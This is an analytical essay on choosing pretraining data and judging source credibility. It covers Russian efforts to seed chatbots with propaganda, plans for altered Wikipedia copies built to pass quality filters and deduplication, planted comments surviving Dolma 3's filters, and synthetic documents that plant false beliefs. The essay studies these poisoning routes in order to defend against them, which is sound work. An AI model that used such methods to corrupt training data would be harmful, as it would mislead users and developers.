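| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | Ten narrow claims and three well-known ones | 5% supported the claim |
| GDI, October 2026 | Topics with little or no mainstream coverage | 70% (Claude) and 71% (Mistral) repeated the claim |

These percentages measure different things. In answers that repeated the claim, Claude flagged or contradicted it 60% of the time and presented it as true 28% of the time, compared with 20% and 48% for Mistral. Answers that presented the claim as true made up about 20% of all the Claude answers GDI counted and 34% of the Mistral answers. Since GDI chose topics where the models were likely to fail, the figures are weak evidence of how they answer ordinary questions.

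One question was whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a village in Ukraine. GDI says it had not. Claude's answer attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and said it could find no independent confirmation. Mistral's answer changed each of the eight times it was asked, ranging from "no evidence" to a plain yes.

GDI also tried blocking 191 sites from Claude's search results. Sites on the list appeared in the results for 30 of 34 answers without the block and for one with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the false claim was similar, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. The sample is too small to rule out a benefit. The claims may also have been available on unlisted sites, a problem that Chinese state text also poses for blocklists.

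Data voids and grooming can occur together, because people trying to influence chatbots have good reason to publish on subjects nobody else covers. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes "LLM grooming" as an attempt to exploit data voids. Lawfare argues that some chatbot failures are side effects of false stories spreading widely, while others result from deliberate attempts to corrupt the systems. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that someone may create a data void on purpose, but their evidence is stronger on when a campaign succeeds than on what its organisers intended.

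### Search results or training data

Most of this evidence concerns retrieval. Alyukov and colleagues chose chatbots connected to search engines, and GDI examined what its two models found on the web. In a test around August, Claude's answer about Volnoye cited a report from 19 July, which leaves almost no time for a model to have learned the claim in training. NewsGuard's percentage does not separate claims that models retrieved from claims they learned in training.

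Li and colleagues tested retrieval by asking four models, in the languages of the countries involved, which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to, and varying the documents the models received. Adding Wikipedia articles made the English answers agree more often with a reference based on Wikipedia in seven of eight settings, which is partly to be expected. Adding state media articles reduced agreement in eight of 16 settings and raised it in two.

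Answers also differed more between languages when each question came with articles from the country where that language is spoken. English articles aimed at foreigners had a stronger effect than the same country's articles for its own citizens. When the models received articles from every country in a dispute at once, their answers became more consistent across languages, but no more accurate.

Only the documents changed, so these effects are causal, but they apply only to retrieval. Of the studies described here, only the Llama experiment changed a model's training text and measured the effect on its political answers. It used Chinese newspaper articles, so it makes an effect from Pravda articles plausible but does not show that one exists. Researchers could test for such an effect by searching an open corpus for the network's pages and training two otherwise identical models, one with those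 pages and one without.

### Plans for substitute Wikipedias

Leaked documents suggest that at least one Russian contractor has set targets for influencing AI systems. In the Bloomberg News article *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show*, Baker and Bengani (2026) examined 73 files from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm under US, British and EU sanctions for its part in Kremlin disinformation. VSquare reports that leaked files obtained by the news outlet Delfi Estonia also link the agency to the Russian presidential administration.

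One planning paper on Germany that Baker and Bengani describe says the project had created 200,000 web pages. It sets monthly targets of editing 100 articles for search engines and using edited articles to "train" six AI platforms. Baker and Bengani do not explain what the agency meant by "train", which may refer to pretraining, to search results, or simply to typing claims into a chatbot.

Another paper, from April 2026, proposed creating a copy of Wikipedia for Armenia, which was due to vote in June. Editors would identify the most-read pages and add their own claims, including invented crimes by a leading politician. Bloomberg found three sites registered in January that contained copied Wikipedia pages. On one, an article about the Armenian diaspora no longer mentioned the dissolution of the Soviet Union.

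An altered copy of Wikipedia suits quality filters because its articles already have the style that many classifiers score highly. Deduplication might keep the altered version instead of the original, because Dolma 3's pipeline keeps the more recently crawled of two near copies. The original would not necessarily be lost, since the corpus also includes some text taken directly from Wikipedia.

Getting crawled would be harder, because few established sites link to a new one. The three Armenian sites lasted about five months before their hosting company suspended them. Jacob Rogers, a lawyer at the Wikimedia Foundation, told Bloomberg that copies of Wikipedia rarely succeed for long because they lack the editors to keep them up to date. But an outdated copy can still end up in a training corpus, and its pages may remain there long after the site has gone.

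Good evidence indicates that the files are genuine. Bloomberg used historical internet records to confirm that 42 websites visible in the agency's screenshots had existed, and European officials believed the documents were real. The files show what the agency planned and what success it claimed, but it had reason to inflate those claims. Alyukov and colleagues warn that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. The agency recorded more than 10 million views for a false story that Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, had bought a villa in France, but he won the June election decisively.

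## Who decides which sources count as credible

Keeping an altered Wikipedia or a Kremlin news site out of a corpus requires someone to decide which sites to trust. Developers, governments, rating companies and volunteer editors make these decisions for different reasons and by different standards.

### A Latvian company filters its Russian text

TildeOpen, a 30-billion-parameter model from the Latvian company Tilde, covers 34 European languages. Its developers aimed to serve 17 of them, including Russian, equally well. They worried that Russian state-controlled media were filling the public web, and in turn the systems built on language models, with propaganda. They therefore removed web domains that European authorities had banned, using lists such as the one kept by Latvia's media regulator.

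When they examined what was left, *TildeOpen LLM* reports, they still found anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian material. This is unsurprising, given how much Chinese state text Waight and colleagues found on sites with no official connection. The developers then filtered the Russian text by subject, using a method called latent Dirichlet allocation. It treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of word probabilities, so the probability of finding word w in document d is

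p(w | d) = Σ p(w | k) p(k | d)

where the sum runs over the topics k. A program finds the topics that best account for the words in the corpus, and people then read each topic's most typical words to see what it is about. TildeOpen's developers made 200 clusters and deleted those whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT matters. They lost about 5% of their Russian documents.

The method ignores word order, so it treats "Russia attacked Ukraine" and "Ukraine attacked Russia" as identical, and it does not model a document's point of view. A cluster about the war will therefore contain reports by exiled Russian journalists and Russian-speaking Ukrainians as well as Kremlin talking points. The history clusters probably included work on Stalin's purges. The developers do not explain why they removed LGBT material, though hostility to gay people is a common theme in anti-Western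 propaganda. The cut would also remove writing by gay Russians, whom their government already censors.

The corpus has 77.5 billion tokens of Russian. If the deleted documents were of average length, they held about another 4 billion, more than all the Macedonian text in the corpus (3.6 billion). The paper's account of the filtering gives no estimate of how much of the deleted text was propaganda. A few Russian speakers could have made a rough estimate by reading several hundred of the deleted documents.

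The developers still have a reasonable defence. Sorting propaganda from journalism page by page is slow, a model that repeats war propaganda could do harm in Latvia, and 95% of the Russian text remained. They also disclosed what they did.

### China's 5% limit

China regulates the sources of training data directly. Its 2023 Interim Measures bind generative AI services, and a national standard adds detail. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which covers an earlier draft of the standard, links its rules on data sources to Article 7 of the measures. The final version, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" in its number, GB/T 45654, means it is recommended rather than compulsory, but officials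 can use it when companies register chatbots that might influence public opinion. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped to draft it.

Before collecting text from a source (a web domain, a supplier or an existing dataset), a company must check a random sample. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the company may not collect from that source. It must check again after collection. "Illegal and unhealthy" covers 29 risks. Many of them, such as obscenity, discrimination, defamation and breach of privacy, would worry developers anywhere. Others concern the state, including incitement to subvert state power and harm to "the national image".

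The 29 include false information only where it is also harmful. The standard treats gross inaccuracy separately, as a risk for particular services such as medical information, and does not count it towards the 5%. A site full of harmless errors can therefore pass, while a newspaper that accurately reports lead in Chinese drinking water could fail if such stories make up more than 5% of its pages and officials decide that they harm the national image. The company would then lose all of the paper's articles, including those on unrelated subjects such as football.

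Chance also affects the outcome, because the standard sets no sample size for this check. If 4% of a site's pages contain forbidden content, a random sample of 100 pages will exceed the limit about 21% of the time.

Companies must then filter everything they collect. The suggested assessment involves reading at least 4,000 items by hand, of which 96% must be acceptable, and keeping a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords that staff update every week. Companies also need several sources for each language and must "reasonably" combine domestic text with foreign text, which includes text from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. The standard gives no ratio. It forbids collecting pages from sites that disallow crawlers, which protects publishers but also favours state outlets, since they seldom disallow them.

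The Chinese authorities require companies to test their models with at least 500 questions that the models should answer rather than refuse, including some about China's political system, history and image. A developer therefore needs text on those subjects that officials will accept.

It is unclear how strictly China applies these rules. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which translated the Standardization Administration of China's text, doubts in a note that the tougher measures are enforceable, given the fierce competition among Chinese AI companies. A companion standard deals specifically with pretraining data. CSET points out in its introduction to a 2024 draft, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*, that "safety" in the standard includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule.

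### Neutrality as a condition of sale

US federal policy on the models the government buys concerns their outputs more than their training data. Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, named "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) as one of the most destructive ideologies that can distort a model's answers. It requires language models that agencies buy to be truthful when users ask for facts, and it bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into the models' answers unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily see them. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* asks what freedom from "ideological dogmas such as DEI" would mean in practice.

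The White House budget office turned the order into contract terms that December in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The office's director told agencies to ask every vendor for basic documents, such as a summary of how the developer trained the model. Agencies may also ask what the developer did in pretraining that affects factual accuracy, whether any training took place abroad, and whether anyone changed the model to satisfy a foreign government's rules. A company that had filtered its data to meet the Chinese standard would presumably have to disclose it. Under the guidance, agencies should avoid demanding secrets such as a model's weights, and they can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation.

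The memo contains no list of approved sources. It expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

Two large buyers have since applied the policy differently. The Pentagon issued contract templates on 20 October 2026, with a reminder that compliance is mandatory (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, softened its terms after companies complained. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026), which covers comments from Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia, lists the "unbiased AI principles" among the objections. The final clause largely drops that phrase and the ban on ideological judgements (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to "design,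 train, and configure" a model to give accurate answers. But the government may still test for "unsolicited ideological content" and may suspend a model at any time.

The word "train" could cover the choice of sources. Suppose a developer drops a conservative news site because a rater found that it often publishes false stories. The developer would call this accuracy, but the site's owner would call it an ideological judgement. Vought's memo gives agencies no rule for distinguishing the two. It suggests testing models with paired political questions, which might reveal uneven answers but would not show whether the site's rating was wrong.

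### Rating companies

NewsGuard scores news sites out of 100 on nine criteria. Under its published weights, only 22 points depend on whether a site repeatedly publishes false content. Most of the other points reward practices such as correcting errors, separating news from opinion and naming the owner. An outsider can check many of these practices without taking a political position, though a site can have a corrections page and still mislead its readers.

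American conservatives accuse NewsGuard of marking down right-wing sites and thereby costing them advertising. The Federal Trade Commission, under a Trump-appointed chairman, demanded documents from the company in 2025. NewsGuard sued the commission in February 2026, arguing that the government was punishing it for its opinions. Complaints have also come from elsewhere on the political spectrum. Consortium News, an antiwar site, sued after NewsGuard flagged its coverage of Ukraine, and a federal judge dismissed the case in 2025.

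These cases concern free speech, defamation and competition, so a ruling would not show whether the ratings are accurate. A gap between the average scores of left-wing and right-wing sites would not show this either, because it could come from biased raters or from a real difference in how often the sites publish falsehoods. A better test would have people of different political views check the same articles without knowing which sites published them.

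Media Bias/Fact Check is a much smaller operation, which Dave Van Zandt started as a personal project. Academics use it heavily, partly because it is free. Gururangan and colleagues relied on its ratings, as did the study of which news sites block AI crawlers, so any systematic error in the ratings would affect both. Wikipedia's editors consider it generally unreliable as a source for articles, because it is self-published and they doubt its methods.

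### Wikipedia's list

That verdict appears on a public page where Wikipedia's editors grade sources they have repeatedly argued about. The main grades are "generally reliable", "no consensus", "generally unreliable" and "deprecated", which means editors should normally not cite the source at all. Anyone can read the discussions behind a grade. An experienced editor usually closes a major discussion by weighing the arguments as well as counting the votes. The page doesn't cover sources that have never caused a dispute.

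Wikipedia's editors can rate a source differently by subject, which a list of web domains normally does not allow. They have rated Fox News as generally unreliable on politics and science but generally reliable on other subjects. They have rated MSNBC as generally reliable, although the two channels are only 0.06 apart in Lin and colleagues' combined score. Differences like this contribute to accusations of political bias. In 2025, Larry Sanger, a Wikipedia co-founder who is now a critic of the site, called for it to abolish its source blacklists.

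Not all the critics are conservatives. In 2024, Wikipedia editors rated the Anti-Defamation League, a Jewish civil rights group, generally unreliable on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. The league and dozens of other Jewish organisations protested to the Wikimedia Foundation, which replied that volunteers make these decisions.

The classifier used to filter training data for Meta's first LLaMA model learned from pages that Wikipedia cites. When Wikipedia editors deprecate a newspaper and remove links to it, fewer of its articles can serve as examples of good text. A few dozen volunteers in one discussion about encyclopedia citations can therefore slightly affect such a filter without intending to, and they may not know it exists.

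### When a label changes

Even a careful rating can mislead if a developer applies it to the wrong years. State Media Monitor, the database behind Li and colleagues' counts, grades outlets using its own research and interviews with local experts and journalists. Its *2025 State Media Study* (2025) gives the lowest grade to outlets "fully subordinated to state authorities".

From 2022 to 2024, State Media Monitor classed the US Agency for Global Media, the parent of Voice of America, as independent. It moved the agency to its lowest grade in 2025, after President Trump ordered the agency cut to the legal minimum and his administration installed new leaders. State Media Monitor's *U.S. Agency for Global Media (USAGM)* (2025) bases the current grade on reported interference with Voice of America's journalism. In January 2026, for example, NPR reported that an executive had urged editors of the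 Persian service not to book guests who might criticise Trump. Four Voice of America journalists have made similar allegations in a lawsuit, which the government has asked the court to dismiss.

Li and colleagues found 15.7 million English-language pages from American state media in FineWeb. The label determines how they count.

| Labels used | "Controlled" | "Independent" |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0 | 15.7 million |
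| 2025 | 9.2 million | 6.5 million |

Russia has 8.26 million English pages, all from controlled outlets. Under the 2025 labels, the United States therefore supplies more English-language "controlled" text than Russia does, although it supplies none under the previous year's labels. The pages are the same, and most predate the change. A developer who used the 2025 list to block controlled outlets would delete more than a decade of Voice of America reporting because of what later happened to the broadcaster.

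Poland shows the opposite error. State Media Monitor upgraded the country's public television, radio and news agency in 2025, after a change of government in late 2023. Li and colleagues therefore count 95% of the Polish state media pages in FineWeb-2 as independent, although many of them date from years when State Media Monitor itself says the previous government had captured these outlets.

The American figure also depends on which broadcasters count as part of the agency. Li and colleagues gave the same label to Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty and Radio Free Asia, which are separate nonprofit companies that the agency funds. State Media Monitor now says each needs a separate assessment.

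The earlier "independent" label was also open to dispute. Victoria University of Wellington's *Trump silences the Voice of America* (2025) notes that critics had long questioned the broadcasters' independence, partly because the government required them to carry editorials. The article also argues that their editorial systems gave them protection from interference that state-controlled media lack. Neither label captures both points. Li and colleagues acknowledge that applying present labels to the past is a problem and plan to use historical ones.

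### The argument from language ideology

Gururangan and colleagues argue that every selection of text reflects a language ideology, which would mean that no corpus is truly general-purpose. Their argument rests partly on who writes the texts that developers treat as models of quality. In 2018, racial minorities made up 37% of the US population but 17% of newsroom staff and 13% of newsroom leaders. Of the ten people English Wikipedia mentions most often, seven are US presidents and one is a woman, Queen Victoria. Historical archives are not neutral either, since they have often preserved colonisers' words over those of the people they ruled.

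Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith (2023) conclude in *Language Models*, an introductory guide, that what counts as better training data is "a subjective question of values and norms". They hope developers will fit data to different communities instead of assuming one universal standard.

This argument is persuasive about style and subject matter. No measurement could show that a third-person report is better than a first-person one for every purpose, or that a corpus should contain more politics and less cooking. The argument is much less persuasive about accuracy. If the laboratory found 20 micrograms of lead per litre, a report of 2 is wrong whatever dialect it is written in. Gururangan and colleagues rely on this distinction when they criticise the GPT-3 filter for giving reliable and unreliable news similar scores, since that criticism is sound only if some ratings of accuracy are better than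 guesswork.

### Is a low score an injustice?

A stronger moral objection comes from the philosopher Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), which uses the term testimonial injustice for cases where prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker less credibility than the speaker deserves. Her main example is the trial in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where a white jury disbelieves Tom Robinson, a Black defendant, despite the evidence. The jury wrongs him as someone who knows what happened, apart from the sentence that follows.

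A quality classifier that marks down an article from a rural school only partly fits this description. The classifier has no beliefs about rural people, its developers probably did not intend the effect, and Fricker does not count innocent mistakes about credibility as testimonial injustice. But the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued in 2012 that institutions can be unjust even if no one in them is prejudiced, if they judge credibility by markers that some groups had less chance to acquire. One of her examples is standard grammar, which is close to what these classifiers reward.

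It is also debatable whether a filter judges anyone's credibility, because a low score keeps a page out of the training data without anyone accusing its author of lying. Fricker has a category for this too, a pre-emptive form of testimonial injustice in which prejudice stops others from asking certain people what they know. One missing school article makes no difference to a model, but if filters removed most of what a community writes about itself, the model would have to learn about that community from outsiders.

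Whether this happens is a factual question, and the evidence from school newspapers and from the websites in *AboutMe* is mixed.

TildeOpen's topic filter is a harder case because it singled out one language. Many Ukrainians speak Russian as their first language. If a resident of Kharkiv described the bombing in Russian, the filter would probably delete the account, but it would not delete the same account in Ukrainian. The witness would be discounted because of the group of texts the account belongs to, regardless of their own record. The developers could answer that they acted on evidence about Russian-language text, not on prejudice against Russian speakers. That would be a good answer if most of the deleted text was propaganda, but a poor one if an easy check of outlets' records could have identified much of the journalism.

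### Trusting a good record

People who defend credibility ratings can reply that it is reasonable to trust sources with good records more than others. A short calculation shows how much a record can matter. Suppose a surprising claim has a 10% chance of being true before anyone reports it. One outlet reports 95% of true claims of this kind as true, but also 5% of false ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a claim it reports is true is

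(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 0.68

A careless outlet that reports 60% of the true claims and 40% of the false ones would raise the probability only to 14%. A reader who ignored the difference out of fairness would believe more falsehoods. The careless outlet would also have little reason to complain under Fricker's definition, since it would get the credibility its record supports.

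The calculation assumes that somebody has measured the source's record and that the record applies to the claim in question, but most small sites have no measured record. A state broadcaster may be dependable on football and useless on a war its government is fighting, so an average over all its stories would understate its reliability on football and overstate it on the war. A reader can also believe a claim at 68%, but a filter has to keep the page or drop it, and repeating a page in training is a clumsy way to express confidence.

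Defenders also point out that raters largely agree. The comparison by Lin and colleagues partly supports this, which is evidence that ratings are not merely personal taste. But the raters share many assumptions about good journalism. An assessor who applied the Chinese standard could be just as consistent and reach very different verdicts. Agreement within one group shows that people can apply its norms reliably, but not that everyone should accept them.

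The remaining argument, that a developer who filters nothing has also made a choice, is right. An unfiltered crawl still reflects which sites the crawler prioritises and which publishers refuse it, and Gururangan and colleagues agree that some selection is inevitable. Developers are therefore responsible for what they leave in as well as what they take out. But the argument can't justify any particular filter, since TildeOpen's developers and the Chinese authorities could both appeal to it.

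### Which disagreements evidence can settle

Choosing a cutoff involves facts and values together, and it helps to write them separately. Let q be the share of a source's pages that are false, H the harm of training on a false page, and B the benefit of training on an accurate one. Dropping the source is better when

qH > (1 − q)B, which is the same as q > B / (B + H)

Checkers can estimate q by reading a sample of pages. H and B depend partly on experiments that nobody has done at a realistic scale, and partly on what people care about. Someone who thinks a false page does as much harm as an accurate page does good should drop a source only when more than half its pages are false. Someone who thinks a false page does nine times as much harm should drop the source when more than 10% are false. If both agree that 20% of a newspaper's pages are false, the first should keep it and the second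 should drop it.

China's 5% limit corresponds to a ratio of 19 to 1. The dispute there is also about what to count, since Chinese officials count pages that harm the national image whether or not they are false. Better fact-checking would not resolve that disagreement, but it could resolve much of the argument about TildeOpen, because q for the deleted clusters is unknown.

Whether Voice of America managers told editors to avoid Trump's critics is a factual question that emails and testimony could settle. Someone still has to decide how much interference makes a broadcaster "controlled".

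Credibility is even harder to judge when sources cover disputed territory. Russian outlets that say Crimea "rejoined" Russia and Ukrainian outlets that say Russia "annexed" it agree about who governs the peninsula, but not about whether Russia had the right to take it. In their retrieval experiment, Li and colleagues counted agreement with Wikipedia as "factuality", which is a usable measure but treats the judgement of Wikipedia's editors as the correct answer. A developer who removed every page with the word "rejoined" would side with the UN General Assembly, which voted 100 to 11 in 2014 against recognising the change in Crimea's status. The developer could defend this as respect for international law, but the filter would also remove some accurate information, such as figures for the peninsula's water supply.

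## Alternatives to filtering by reputation

Developers can rely less on anyone's list of trusted sources, though they can't entirely avoid judging which sources to trust. Researchers have proposed handling readers' comments separately, ranking pages only against similar pages, choosing text by its measured effect on a model, and keeping doubtful text but telling the model where it came from. The European Union instead requires developers to publish a summary of what they trained on.

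### Separating comments from articles

After finding that planted comments could survive Dolma 3's filters, Graf and colleagues proposed several defences but tested none of them.

One alternative is to separate comments from the main text during extraction. A developer could then delete the comments or filter them more strictly, so a stranger's remark about the laboratory would no longer share the score that the reporter's article received. This would lose some good text, such as a correction posted by the technician who took the water samples. Software may also have trouble telling comments from other discussion. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) used language models to sort web pages by format in *Organize the Web*, and the classifications were so uncertain between comment sections and discussion forums that the researchers merged the two. A rule that also caught forums would remove far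 more text.

Developers could also flag or give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. These make up about 0.8% of crawled pages by Graf and colleagues' rough figures, so even dropping them all would remove little text. But this would penalise a newspaper for having an open comment form, and an attacker could still register accounts on other sites.

Another proposal is to compare copies of a page from successive crawls and treat newly added comments as a warning sign. This would flag almost any live discussion, even though most new comments are genuine. It also requires two copies of the page, and Common Crawl may crawl it only once.

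Website owners can also require accounts, limit how fast people can post and remove repetitive comments. Graf and colleagues point out that a few platforms, such as WordPress, run a large share of comment sections, so changes there would reach many sites.

These measures apply only to text that outsiders add to a page, so they would not affect a false article that an author publishes on their own site.

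### Thresholds within topics and formats

Dolma 3 ranks pages only against others on the same topic, using a topic classifier that Wettig and colleagues developed. They sorted pages into 24 topics and into 24 formats, such as tutorials and academic writing. To do this, they had a large language model label a sample of pages, then trained small classifiers to copy its labels.

To decide how much of each category to include, the researchers trained 512 very small models on different mixtures and fitted a statistical model that predicted test results from the mixture. They did this separately for topics and formats, then multiplied the two sets of proportions. A quality classifier could then choose the highest-scoring pages within each combination of topic and format, so the cutoff score varied between combinations.

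The table gives results for models with 1 billion parameters. HellaSwag tests common sense by asking how a description of an everyday situation continues.

| Selection | Average of nine tasks (%) | HellaSwag (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and deduplication only | 51.6 | 57.5 |
| Chosen mixture, no quality classifier | 54.6 | 60.1 |
| FineWeb-Edu classifier | 54.2 | 56.0 |
| FineWeb-Edu classifier within the mixture | 56.2 | 62.5 |
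| DCLM classifier | 55.1 | 59.0 |
| DCLM classifier within the mixture | 56.1 | 63.1 |

Choosing only the mixture of topics and formats did slightly better than filtering with the FineWeb-Edu classifier. Copying that classifier's own mixture, but picking pages at random within each category, kept 84% of its average gain. The same test on DCLM's classifier kept 35%. Much of the FineWeb-Edu classifier's gain therefore comes from preferring certain topics and formats rather than from recognising good pages within them.

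The best mixture for MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, contained far more science, history and health, while the best one for HellaSwag contained more about hobbies and fashion, and many more tutorials. Wettig and colleagues conclude that "quality" depends on the task. They also warn that the predicted mixtures are sensitive to noise and may not carry over to larger models.

The method takes a lot of computing relative to training a small model. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, the two sets of 512 trial models used nearly twice as much computing as one of the final models. For a much larger model, the added computing would be minor. The researchers acknowledge that the categories don't record whether a page is accurate and miss things such as factual errors and misspellings.

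### Combining several kinds of quality

Zhuang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-rater*, addressed the narrowness of a single score by combining 25 of them. Some count simple features such as sentences and words. Others measure resemblance to books or Wikipedia, or imitate a language model's ratings for educational value, professionalism, readability, reasoning and cleanliness. The combined score for a page x is

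Q(x) = Σ wⱼ Qⱼ(x)

where Qⱼ(x) is the page's score on measure j and wⱼ is the weight of that measure. The researchers tried many random sets of weights, trained a small model on the pages each set selected, and measured how well it predicted a fixed collection of text. They then estimated which weights would work best.

A model with 1.3 billion parameters averaged 47.0% on the tests after training on text chosen with all 25 scores. Random selection gave 43.8%, and the best single score, for educational value, gave 46.2%. Selecting for resemblance to Wikipedia gave 43.2%, worse than choosing at random. This is a reason to doubt that an encyclopedia is the natural standard of quality, although Wikipedia-like text did help on questions of general knowledge.

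One good score gave most of the gain, and combining several added less than a point. Combining them probably adds little protection against deception either, since a fluent false article could do well on almost every measure, including the score for "facts and trivia", because a false page can be full of specific claims.

### Choosing text by its effect on a model

Instead of asking what good text looks like, a developer can estimate what each document does to a model. One training step on document d changes the model's error on a set of target examples V by approximately

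−η ∇L_V · ∇ℓ_d

Here L_V is the error on the targets, ℓ_d is the error on the document, and η is the step size. ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which changing the model's parameters would raise an error fastest. If the two gradients point in similar directions, learning to predict the document also improves performance on the targets.

This measure can penalize a page for being false, which a quality classifier can't reliably do. If a target question asks how much lead the laboratory found in the town's water, training on a page with the wrong figure makes the model less likely to give the right answer. But someone has to include that question, and a page that makes a false claim about a subject no target covers may still look useful because of its style or other contents.

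*DsDm* (2024) selected text by its estimated effect on a model's performance at particular tasks. Models trained on this text matched models trained with ten times as much computing on randomly chosen text. For SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, methods that selected text similar to the test did no better than random selection. *DsDm* did better, although the documents it chose often did not share SQuAD's format.

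Measuring the effect of every page is impractical for billions of documents, so developers usually train a small model to predict which pages will help. That model is again a classifier that may rely on style. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* instead ranks pages by their similarity to benchmark questions, which takes less computation. Across more than 500 models, this method matched the results of DCLM's filtered text with less than half the computing. Choosing pages similar to the ten standard benchmarks used in the evaluation weakened the models' broader abilities. Results on those ten were still competitive when pages were chosen for their similarity to 39 other benchmarks.

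The paper begins with the observation that "Every data selection method inherently has a target." The choice of target can determine whether selection helps at all. *DAiSy* (2026) selected text during training by its estimated usefulness for a set of target documents. Models improved on benchmarks when the targets were 721 pages that FineWeb-Edu's classifier had rated highly, even though the set contained no benchmark questions. They did no better than with random selection when the targets were ordinary FineWeb pages spread evenly over topics. *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) compared estimates of which documents were useful for seven programming tasks. For most pairs of tasks, the estimates showed little or no agreement, and for some they conflicted.

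So the value judgement has moved from the choice of sources to the choice of tasks. A developer who tests only school science will find that a careful account of a local election has no measurable value, even if they never decided that local news is unimportant. If the developer publishes the list of tasks, outsiders can argue about it more easily than about how a classifier scores documents. They could ask for questions about their own region or language and see what difference those make.

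### Telling the model where text came from

All the methods so far decide how much of a page to use. A developer could instead keep a dubious page and give the model its web address. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put each page's domain name in front of its text for the first 90% of training. The quantity to minimise becomes

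−Σ log p(x_t | c, x₁, …, x_{t−1})

where c is the address. The model practises predicting only the page's text, not the address, but its predictions can now depend on where the text came from. The last 10% of training uses ordinary pages without addresses. When the researchers left out this final stage, the model did much worse on questions that came without an address.

A model with 1.6 billion parameters averaged 56.7% on ten tasks after training on 160 billion tokens with web addresses added. An ordinary model scored 55.7% after training on the same amount of text and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%. Adding the addresses takes almost no extra work, because most crawls already record them. The method also helped models of other sizes, from 600 million to 8 billion parameters, though the team trained each model only once.

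In another experiment, researchers changed the label in front of each page and compared the results. The comparison suggests that the earlier result has an explanation other than models learning which sites deserve trust.

| Label | Average of ten tasks (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 55.7 |
| Domain name | 56.7 |
| Random code for each domain | 56.7 |
| Only the ending, such as "org" | 56.2 |
| Short description of the topic, written by a language model | 56.6 |

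A random code worked as well as the real name, so the benefit does not depend on the model recognising a name such as Wikipedia's. Gao and colleagues suggest that the grouping may help a model learn which sources are useful, or may only help it organise what it learns, without distinguishing sources by quality. Their experiments don't show which explanation is right.

Later work supports the use of addresses. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), models trained with full addresses on 60 billion tokens matched ordinary models trained on 100 billion, while labels giving a quality score or a broad topic and format did not speed up training. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that more detailed labels also helped, but that combining two helpful kinds did not help further. *MAPLE* (2026) reports a modest but consistent benefit from keeping addresses and countries with news articles, in tests where the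 right answer depends on the place. It suggests adding publication dates so that a model could distinguish answers that were right at different times. Dates would also let a model treat a broadcaster's reports differently before and after a change in editorial control.

Labels can also help developers trace errors. *DebugLM* (2026) trains a model to name the dataset behind an answer when a developer switches on a special mode. This could lead the developer to a bad dataset but not to an individual false page, because each label covers a whole dataset.

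### Do models learn to trust reliable sources?

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) tested this directly with invented sources. The researchers replaced the names of famous people with meaningless aliases and continued training an existing model in two stages.

1. The model saw statements linking aliases to people, such as one saying that "xyz" meant Cleopatra, and separate questions and answers about the aliases. Each statement began with one of two random tags. Statements with one tag always agreed with the answers, and statements with the other always contradicted them.
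2. The model then saw statements about new aliases, with the same two tags but no questions or answers.

Afterwards, the model answered questions about the new aliases better when the statement had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant. Nothing in the second stage showed which statements were true, so the model must have carried over what it had learned about the tags. The effect became noticeable at about 1 billion parameters and was stronger in larger models.

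However, when the researchers asked directly for the person's name, statements with a completely new tag worked even better than those with the reliable tag, a result they could not explain. They also concede that they used toy data and have not yet found the effect in the kind of text that real models train on.

*Taken out of context* (2023) reports a similar result with two fictitious news sources that gave conflicting descriptions of chatbots. Models learned to favor the source whose descriptions had more often matched the other training examples.

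But more realistic documents gave a different result. *Believe It or Not* (2025) trained models on up to 40,000 synthetic documents that supported a false claim, and varied how credible the documents looked. The models accepted the claim equally firmly whether the documents attributed it to well-known people and institutions, to invented ones or to nobody. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some tests. Whether the documents were consistent and stated the claim directly mattered more.

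These findings are compatible. The training data for Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model showed how reliable each tag was, whereas a synthetic document containing a famous name provides no such evidence about that name. Adding addresses is therefore not enough to make a model discount unreliable sources. The training data must also contain enough evidence about which addresses are reliable, and nobody has yet shown that a real crawl does.

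A warning at the time of answering may not work well either. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave two models multiple-choice questions along with a prediction from a source of stated reliability. If the source is right with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random, its prediction should multiply the odds of the chosen option, relative to any other, by

3r / (1 − r)

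A prediction with 25% reliability should change nothing, and one with 0% reliability should lead the model to rule out the predicted answer. But both models moved towards the predicted answer in both cases. The experiment tested how models use text in a prompt, not what they learn in training.

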